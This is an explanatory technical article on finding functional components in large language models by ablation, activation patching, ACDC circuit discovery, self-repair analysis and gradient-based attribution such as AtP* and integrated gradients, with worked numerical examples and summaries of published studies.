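# Finding functional components in large language models without labels: ablation, gating and their limits of scale

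## What counts as a functional component, and what working without labels means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Nobody decides during training which part of the network will close brackets and which will add numbers, and the finished model comes with no record of which part does what. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the model's internals. One of its basic tasks is to find functional components, the parts of a model on which a behaviour depends. The behaviour is usually specified in advance. Models have too many parts to examine by hand. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000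 neurons.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector at each position, as it passes through the layers, is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and takes a weighted mix of what it reads there. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the neurons.

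In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole computation as a running sum. Leaving out normalisation, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the vector for the input token and each attention term is itself a sum over heads. Because of this additive form, removing a part has a clear meaning. A head's contribution is one term, and an experimenter can delete the term or shrink it and let everything else run. (Everything else will not run exactly as before, since later layers now read a stream that lacks the term.) A component is any part of a model that an experimenter can remove or scale separately. Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average, and measuring how the model's behaviour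 changes.

Studies usually measure behaviour by next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A damaging ablation raises this loss. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and set three chosen neurons to zero, one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three, which gives losses of 0.30, 0.78 and 12.2 in natural logarithms. Some studies instead measure the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers. Others use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved, with zero meaning no change.

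The searcher chooses how finely to divide the model. Whole layers are the coarsest unit in common use. Attention heads are smaller, but few enough to test one at a time. Neurons are finer still, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident relation, so removing one may disturb several behaviours at once. A search can also work on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. Edges give a better picture of how information flows, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 508,000 of them, counting one for each pair of heads in different layers and excluding MLPs. A circuit is a set of components, sometimes with the edges between them, that someone claims carries out a given behaviour.

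Researchers have to construct two further kinds of unit. Sparse features are an attempt to get round polysemantic neurons, and the most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that learns to expand activation vectors from one place in the model into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuild the original vectors from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error while keeping most of the list at zero, through a penalty or a hard cap, so that each vector becomes a sum of a few learned directions, which are the sparse features. An experimenter can subtract one from the residual stream much as one deletes a head. A transcoder is similar, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In both cases the quality of the units depends on the training. Barez and colleagues put the share of features that almost never activate at 10 to 50%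 in a poorly tuned autoencoder.

The other constructed unit is a piece of a weight matrix. The researcher splits the weights rather than the activations, writing a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices that can be removed one at a time.

### Active, decodable, needed

A component can be active during a behaviour without the behaviour depending on it. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tests this in a small experiment. Switching off the 28 neurons (about 0.006% of the model's total) with the highest average impact scores across inputs did negligible harm, as did switching off 28 at random. Switching off the 28 whose scores differed most between random inputs and examples from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, cut performance by 17.8%.

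A behaviour can depend on a group of neurons without depending much on any one of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six moved the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Other components are needed for too many behaviours to be identified with one. The model needs the three neurons behind the "Paris" collapse to name the capital of France, but they shouldn't be called geography neurons. Qin and colleagues located them with a single 30-token passage from Wikipedia, and masking such neurons wrecked the prediction of ordinary text in the models they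 tested. A functional component, in the useful sense, is therefore one that a behaviour depends on and that other behaviours depend on less.

People easily mistake a third property, decodability, for need. Researchers test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

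Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which predicting a closing bracket requires knowing the most recent unclosed bracket. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions found with the probe did not reduce accuracy at all. Blocking the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

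So the probe had found real information about depth, but the model's accuracy did not depend on the directions where the probe found it. The model may still use depth, because when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found signs that these directions help decide where attention goes. Their models were also small, with only two layers and one head in each layer.

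The same result appears less clearly in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and ranked sparse features both by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two rankings shared about 12% of their top entries. Ablating the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average over five runs, compared with 5.9% for an equal number of features from the probe's list alone and 1.0% for random features. On held-out data the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, a modest gap, and the probe's own features clearly had some effect. Still, the comparison shows that a good probe is a poor guide to which features matter most.

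A probe can recover a property from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes did about equally well whether or not the task on which a model had trained required the property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues address this by removing the property from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its main task. The drop in performance has to exceed the drop from removing the same amount of random information, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains. Probes can also miss information that a model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, a probe could recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, although swapping those activations between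 images changed the model's answer.

### How much supervision a search uses

Methods for finding components differ in how much they depend on labels, and probes are at one end of this range because a person must choose the concept and label every input for it. The truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, for example, was built from statements about cities, inventors and chemical symbols, each labeled true or false. Probing can find only concepts that somebody thought to label.

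One step along, the researcher labels no concepts but writes contrast pairs, which are matched inputs that differ only in the detail under study, and chooses in advance which answer token to watch. The standard example is "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Alice". Changing the second "John" to "Alice" makes "John" the right completion. The researcher can then copy one head's output from the first sentence into the model's run on the second, a procedure called activation patching, and see whether the prediction shifts towards "Alice". This works well for tasks that fit a template, but Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Head Gating* that few do. They quote two problems from a mathematics benchmark, one on an infinite sum of cosines and one on the complex roots of a quadratic, and doubt that any single template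 could fit both. A worked solution also runs over many tokens, so there is no single answer token to watch.

Some methods need only a dataset to define the task. The researcher gathers text in which the behaviour occurs and measures the model's next-token loss on it. Causal head gating, for instance, multiplies each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It fits these gates using only the loss on collections of mathematical, syntactic or commonsense questions with their answers.

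Some methods don't even start from a task. Shilov and colleagues ran ten million prompts of general text through Llama-3.1-8B, grouped neurons that repeatedly ranked among the most influential on the same prompts, and only then looked at what the groups did. This search found the neurons for "an". *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar search that sorts neurons into modules by their joint activity and identifies the topic of each module's inputs at the same time.

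Researchers call both of these last two arrangements "unsupervised". Shilov and colleagues mean that no one specified a function in advance. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, use the word for a method that starts from given prompts and groups the model's own sampled continuations, so no one specifies the target output. The difference matters because finding addition components in a search over general text is much stronger evidence that the model has a separate part for addition than finding them with prompts chosen to involve addition.

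Even the second kind of search usually relies on some prior knowledge. In the study by Shilov and colleagues, a quarter of the main prompt collection was mathematical text, and they added 500,000 prompts from smaller sources chosen to target behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. They also tested their scoring method by checking whether it recovered arithmetic neurons that earlier work had found using predefined tasks. These choices are sensible, but they bias the search towards what people already expected to find.

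The measure can also bring labels back. Next-token loss on worked mathematics needs no annotation of concepts, but a person or another model wrote the solutions, and those solutions act as labels. Because the solutions are mostly ordinary words and formatting, a loss averaged over every token will credit components that keep the English grammatical as well as any that do the mathematics. The researcher can avoid this by restricting the loss to certain tokens, but choosing those tokens is again a decision about what the task is.

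The share of predictions counted as explained also depends on the thresholds. Shilov and colleagues counted a group as explaining part of a prediction if removing it shifted the output by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers shifted the output by at most 0.2. By that rule, the groups explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of held-out prompts. The same groups explained the contributions of at least twelve layers for 3.3% of prompts.

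### The steps of a search

Most published methods for studying circuits find the important components first and then work out their roles. *S^3martCirc* (2026) argues that importance and role depend on each other and proposes determining them together. Finding the components takes five steps in every method.

1. Choose the units. Coarse units keep the number of candidates low and lump different jobs together. Fine units do the reverse. With sparse features there is an extra source of error, since the autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly and a search over its features cannot see what it missed.

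2. Choose the data and the measure. The data may be a single prompt or a whole collection. Averaging over a collection smooths out the quirks of individual prompts, and it can also hide the fact that the model handles some of them by a different route.

3. Score the units. The direct way is to ablate each one and record the change in the measure. Where there are too many for that, researchers use an attribution, an estimate computed from gradients of what ablating or patching the unit would do, or they learn gates.

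4. Select a set. Taking every unit above some score is the simplest rule, and the neurons for "an" show how it can go wrong: each of the six does almost nothing when removed alone, so a search that scored neurons by single ablations would probably discard them all.

5. Test the set by intervening on it as a whole, using prompts that played no part in finding it. The set is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the set is left working. Random sets of the same size give the baseline, and unrelated behaviours show whether the damage is specific. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they put the share of behavioural variance that one typically explains at 60 to 80%.

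## Removing components and measuring the damage

An ablation sweep removes every component in turn and records the damage that each removal does. The experimenter runs the intact model on a set of prompts and records a baseline, such as the average loss, then replaces one component's output, runs the same prompts again and takes the difference. That component goes back to normal before the next one comes out. If P is a measure of error, the score of component A in model M is

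$$\Delta(A) = P(M \text{ without } A) - P(M)$$

A sweep therefore costs one extra run of the model for each component on each prompt.

Researchers can measure the error after an ablation against the correct answer or against the intact model's prediction. An ablation that corrects one of the model's mistakes lowers the first kind of error and raises the second. The second is usually the better choice for studying how the model works, including how it makes mistakes.

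### An early sweep

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran sweeps of this kind on an English-to-French translation transformer and on BERT, a transformer language model from Google. They set the output of one attention head at a time to zero. In the part of the translation model that processes the English sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, at a level where chance alone would produce about one. Four of those eight removals improved the translations. The largest change from removing any single head was a loss of 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05, on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

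The researchers also cut individual layers down to their single best head. For most layers this barely hurt translation, but for the last layer connecting the French output to the English input, it lowered the score by 13.56 points.

Michel and colleagues concluded only that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". When they removed heads cumulatively, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. They chose the order of removal with a gradient-based score, which worked better than ranking heads by the damage each caused when removed alone. So there was already evidence in 2019 that single removals are a poor guide to which heads can be removed together.

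### The replacement value

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn at random. Resample ablation is therefore a form of activation patching with an arbitrary source. Activation patching usually takes the value from a matched prompt instead, and only this option needs contrast pairs.

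Ablating the same head can leave a model undecided or make it confidently wrong, depending on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head outputs 9 when the answer is "Alice" and 11 when it is "John", and a later layer subtracts 10 and uses the sign of the result to choose the name. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10, which leaves 0 after the subtraction, so the later layer has no preference. Resampling gives the right sign half the time. Patching from a matched prompt with the other answer always gives the wrong sign. Zero ablation leaves −10, a signal for "Alice" ten times stronger than any the later layer would normally receive, so the model is confidently wrong when the answer is "John".

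Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because later layers take it as evidence of a different input or because it conflicts with everything else they are reading. Only deletion tells us how important the component is. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with whichever constant hurts the model least:

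$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here M_A(X, a) is the model run on input X with the component's output fixed at a, and the loss 𝓛 measures the distance from the intact model's prediction. They call this optimal ablation. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. There is no formula for the optimal constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, separately for each component.

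They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, using the task from the "Alice and John" example, known as indirect object identification (IOI). The last column of this table is the reciprocal of their median ratios, so it gives the damage measured by each method as a multiple of the damage under optimal ablation.

| Method | What replaces the output | Contrast pairs needed? | Damage for the median component |
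|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | No | 9.0 times |
| Resample ablation | Output on a random prompt | No | 5.6 times |
| Mean ablation | Average output on the task | No | 3.0 times |
| Patching from a matched prompt | Output with the names changed | Yes | 1.1 times |
| Optimal ablation | Best-fitting constant | No | 1 |

So about eight-ninths of the damage measured with zero ablation for a typical component is unrelated to losing information about the prompt. Zero ablation also distorts the ranking of components. Its rank correlation with matched-prompt patching was 0.590, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation.

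A smaller measured effect isn't necessarily more accurate, though. If a head contributes the same thing on every prompt in the dataset, such as a general push towards names, the mean over that dataset preserves the contribution in full, and a fitted constant can too. The head then scores zero even if the model couldn't do the task without it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses mean ablation and calls it the conservative choice because it keeps the average output in place. Taking the mean over general text instead of task prompts would expose such a head, but it would also cause more spoofing.

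Matched prompts take work to write, and they may not remove all the information that a true deletion would. The two sentences share most of their words, so the replacement value still depends on the original prompt and may carry some of its information.

### ACDC: removing connections one after another

A sweep scores each part but doesn't assemble the parts into a circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated that step with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It removes edges, keeping each successful removal in place while testing the next.

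1. Draw the model as a graph of heads and MLPs joined by edges. Choose task prompts, a corrupted version of each one, and a threshold τ.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
3. Starting from the output, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the stored corrupted value. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's.
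4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ since the last permanent removal, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the other edges into that node, then for the nodes before it, back to the input.

One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and they covered all five of the circuit's component types.

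The threshold τ sets the size of the circuit, but it limits the damage from each removal, not the total. After k removals, the total divergence is only guaranteed to be below kτ. Removing 30,000 edges with τ at 0.01 gives a bound of 300, which is too loose to be useful, so the finished circuit needs to be tested separately.

The order in which ACDC tests edges also matters, because each test runs on a model without the edges already removed. ACDC is greedy and never revisits an edge. Conmy and colleagues let the user choose the order. They worked from later layers to earlier ones and report one task on which changing the order changed the result.

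Their results also depended on the corrupted prompts and the measure. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros, the reverse of what one would expect from the table above. ACDC also tended to miss heads that push against the correct answer. When the measure is the gap between the right name and the wrong one, removing such a head improves the score, so ACDC deletes it. With KL divergence, ACDC kept these heads only at very small thresholds.

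### Making each run cheaper

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. In ablation experiments generally, an experimenter can reduce computation without changing the method by storing the baseline activations and restarting from the affected layer, since nothing upstream of an ablated component changes. This saves about half the computation in a sweep over all layers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, reduce the computation each run needs by using less precise numbers. Converting the whole model from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers ruins the search. The effect of one edge is often smaller than the smallest step the 8-bit format can represent, which they put at 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, so the effect rounds to zero. An effect large enough to avoid this can still disappear when the model adds it to a much larger number in the residual stream.

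Per Attention Head Quantization, a method from Wang and colleagues, keeps the head under test at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 and the rest of the model at 16. ACDC tests edges in a known order, so the program can load the next head's precise weights from ordinary memory while the current calculation is still running. On GPT-2, they report about 80% less running time and roughly 30% less memory than standard ACDC. Each run is about five times faster, but the method doesn't reduce the number of runs, which grows fastest with model size. They tested only GPT-2 and two smaller models. Estimating the effects of removals with gradients saves more because it avoids most of the runs, but it introduces approximation error.

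### Two heads that can do the same job

Removing components one at a time also misses redundancy, and more precise measurements would not fix this. Suppose heads A and B can each do a job alone, and the model scores 1 when the job gets done and 0 when it doesn't. Removing either head leaves the score at 1, because the other can still do the job, but removing both drops it to 0. A sweep of single removals would therefore measure no damage from either head, and anyone who discarded every head with zero measured damage would destroy the behaviour. The six neurons for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B behave much like this.

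ACDC does a little better here. It removes the first head's connections without hurting performance, keeps the second's because removing them too would hurt it, and returns a circuit that works. But the circuit contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order in which ACDC tests them.

Patching can also go in the other direction, starting from a corrupted run in which neither head does its job and restoring one head's original output. Restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back, so both now score 1. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares restoration with zeroing the same components in the original run and finds that the effect sizes differ. It treats the gap as a difference between two operations, rather than a sign that one is a faulty estimate of the other. That is clearly right in the two-head case, because restoring a head tests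 whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model can manage without it.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, offers a way to divide the credit. Imagine starting with no heads and switching them on in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement it makes at the moment it joins. For n heads, with N the set of all heads and v(S) the score when only the set S is working,

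$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With two heads there are two orders. A improves the score by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, ½, and the same goes for B. The two values add up to 1, the total improvement from both heads.

But the formula requires the score of every subset of heads, and n heads have 2ⁿ subsets. That means four measurements for two heads, 1,048,576 for twenty, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Sampling random orders gives an estimate, though each order takes about as many runs as an entire sweep.

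Two heads could share a job in three simple ways that all give the same Shapley values, so the experimenter can't determine which one applies from even exact values.

| Arrangement | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Each does half the job | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| The job needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

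The rows differ in how the damage from removing parts together compares with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Joint damage greater than the sum is a sign of redundancy, while smaller joint damage suggests that the parts work as a chain. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint removals, which is feasible, but it would not reveal a function that any one of three heads can perform.

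If the main heads are already known, a method that needs less compute works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes them first, then looks for heads whose removal now does more damage than it did in the intact model. It was tested on IOI in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the correct name to the output and eight backups. An ordinary sweep ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 94% for the conditional sweep and 50% for guessing. The method requires roughly one extra sweep, but someone has to find the main heads first, so it would not work on a redundant set with no clear main heads.

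### Self-repair

The backups in GPT-2 small are a case of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an ablated one, making the measured damage too small. Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the predicted token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the component is ablated and later layers can respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also removes an input that later layers use.

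In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later parts of a model often make up for some of the damage when a layer is removed. They replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. When they replaced middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest from late MLPs that normally push the leading answer down but pushed less once its support had weakened. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. The study also reports that 92% of the variance was explained at layer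 23, which measures how predictable the compensation was and should not be confused with the share restored.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation has missed 60% of the head's contribution.

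In a plot with each head's direct effect on the horizontal axis and the change in logit after ablation on the vertical axis, heads without repair lie on the line y = −x. Heads that later components partly repair lie between that line and the horizontal axis. Rushing and Nanda measured Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens and found that many heads fall in that region on average. Repair of the same head varied widely between tokens, which makes single-prompt ablations risky. It could be almost absent on one token and more than complete on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

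Some of the repair is only arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, if the correct token's logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, without any other component compensating for its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer this figure only as a rough indication.

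The replacement value matters here too. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the scale change produced apparent repair on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. Holding it fixed at least lets an experimenter separate this effect from changes in other components.

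*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair more finely in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Ablating ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of it by contributing more. Heads that normally suppress the copied answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14. Compensation also appeared in a smaller model after crude rounding of the heads' weights, so zeroing heads isn't the only way to trigger it.

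"Repair" may be the wrong word for the suppression part. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the intact model and that ablation only reveals it. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 without any new mechanism switching on. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this kind of opposition during normal operation in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. Each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it adjusted the reversal to the strength of that contribution. GPT-2 didn't show the pattern, and much of the detailed work on self-repair uses GPT-2, so the percentages from that work may not carry over to newer models.

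Self-repair harms a search for circuits less than one might expect from these numbers. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error in their scores often leaves them ranked at the top. The search is more likely to miss components near the cut-off and those with nearly complete backups. For these, a low ablation score is weak evidence of unimportance unless the direct effect is also low. Checking the direct effect works only for components that write directly to the answer. A head early in a chain may have almost no direct effect, so the remaining test is to remove it together with its likely substitutes.

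## Estimating every removal at once from gradients

Running the model separately for each component is manageable for the heads of GPT-2 small but not for the neurons of a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron separately at each token position, which gives 2.7 billion neuron activations for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, avoids the separate runs by estimating all the effects from gradients.

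### The straight-line estimate

The method uses the backward pass, which training also uses to adjust a model's weights. The backward pass starts from a measure of the output, such as the loss, and works back through the network to compute the gradient of that measure with respect to every activation. The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as an activation moves slightly from its current value.

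Write m(n) for the measure when a component's output is n and later layers respond as usual. Patching moves n from its value on the prompt under study, n_clean, to its value on a matched prompt, n_patch. The true effect is m(n_patch) − m(n_clean). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m with its tangent at n_clean:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

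The experimenter runs both prompts and stores the activations, then runs one backward pass from the clean prompt and computes this product for each component. The backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the experimenter can score every component in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as one or two forward passes.

The estimate is good where the curve is nearly straight over the step. For example, an attention head might divide its attention between two positions, A and B. Softmax turns the head's scores for the two positions into weights that add up to 1. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the weight on A is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the slope of p is p(1 − p). Suppose the measure is p, and patching the head's query (the vector used to score each position) changes d.

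| | Change in d | Slope at the start | Estimated change in p | True change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced attention | 0.5 to −0.5 | 0.235 | −0.235 | −0.245 |
| Saturated attention | 8 to −2 | 0.000335 | −0.0034 | −0.880 |

With balanced attention, the estimate is 4% too small. With saturated attention, it is about 260 times too small because the head starts with nearly all its weight on A, where the curve is flat. If the gradient is taken at the other end of the same step, at d = −2, the estimated change is 1.05, which is 19% too large. The error therefore depends heavily on which of the two prompts is used to compute the gradient.

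The choice of measure can cause the same failure for every component at once. KL divergence from the intact model's prediction is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component's score is zero too. The difference between two answers' logits doesn't have this problem.

### The false negatives that AtP\* corrects

Kramár and colleagues use attribution to rank components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones and keep the exact measurements. This catches overestimates, but a component whose estimate is far too low never gets patched. They found two common causes of such false negatives and corrected for them in a method they call AtP\*.

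One cause is saturated attention. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly after changing a query or a key (the vector at each position that queries are compared with), and to use the gradient only for the computation after the weights. In the saturated example, this gives the correct value, −0.880. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

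The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers, which self-repair makes common. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. If Î_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked, the score is

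$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\right|\right]$$

where the average runs over prompt pairs. In a model with 36 layers, suppose the whole indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.01. The score is 1.34/35, or about 0.038. That is still too low, but it is nearly four times the plain estimate and may be enough to get the component patched. The extra cost is L backward passes, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

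On a prompt pair about countries (Barcelona and Spain, Beijing and China), GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that plain attribution had badly missed in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less in tests that averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

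Across Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution found the most important components with less computation than the other shortcuts Kramár and colleagues tried, and the corrections improved it further. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so it doesn't seem to need closely matched prompts. They tested few prompt pairs because checking the estimates requires the full sweep that the method is meant to avoid.

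They also offer a way to put an upper bound on the effect of any component a search left off its list. The method patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then turns the difference into the bound. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can still miss a redundant group. Even perfect estimates would miss a group like the six neurons for "an", because attribution scores one component at a time.

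### From components to edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. For an edge that carries the output z_u of component u to a later component v, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{patch}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

The score uses the gradient at the input of v, so it covers only the part of u's influence that enters through v. By the chain rule, a component's own score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so a component that helps through one edge and harms through another may score near zero even when both edges have scores of large magnitude.

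Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, credit the method to Syed, Rager and Conmy, who found that it outperformed ACDC. The method scores every edge with the same three passes instead of ACDC's separate runs. Unlike ACDC, it doesn't account for earlier removals. It also still uses a tangent, so saturation affects it too.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

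Integrated gradients deal with saturation by sampling the slope at several points between the two values:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla m\!\left(n_{\text{patch}} + \tfrac{k}{N}(n_{\text{clean}} - n_{\text{patch}})\right)$$

In the saturated example, using ten points gives an estimated change of −0.926, compared with the true change of −0.880. This reduces the error from a factor of 260 to 5%.

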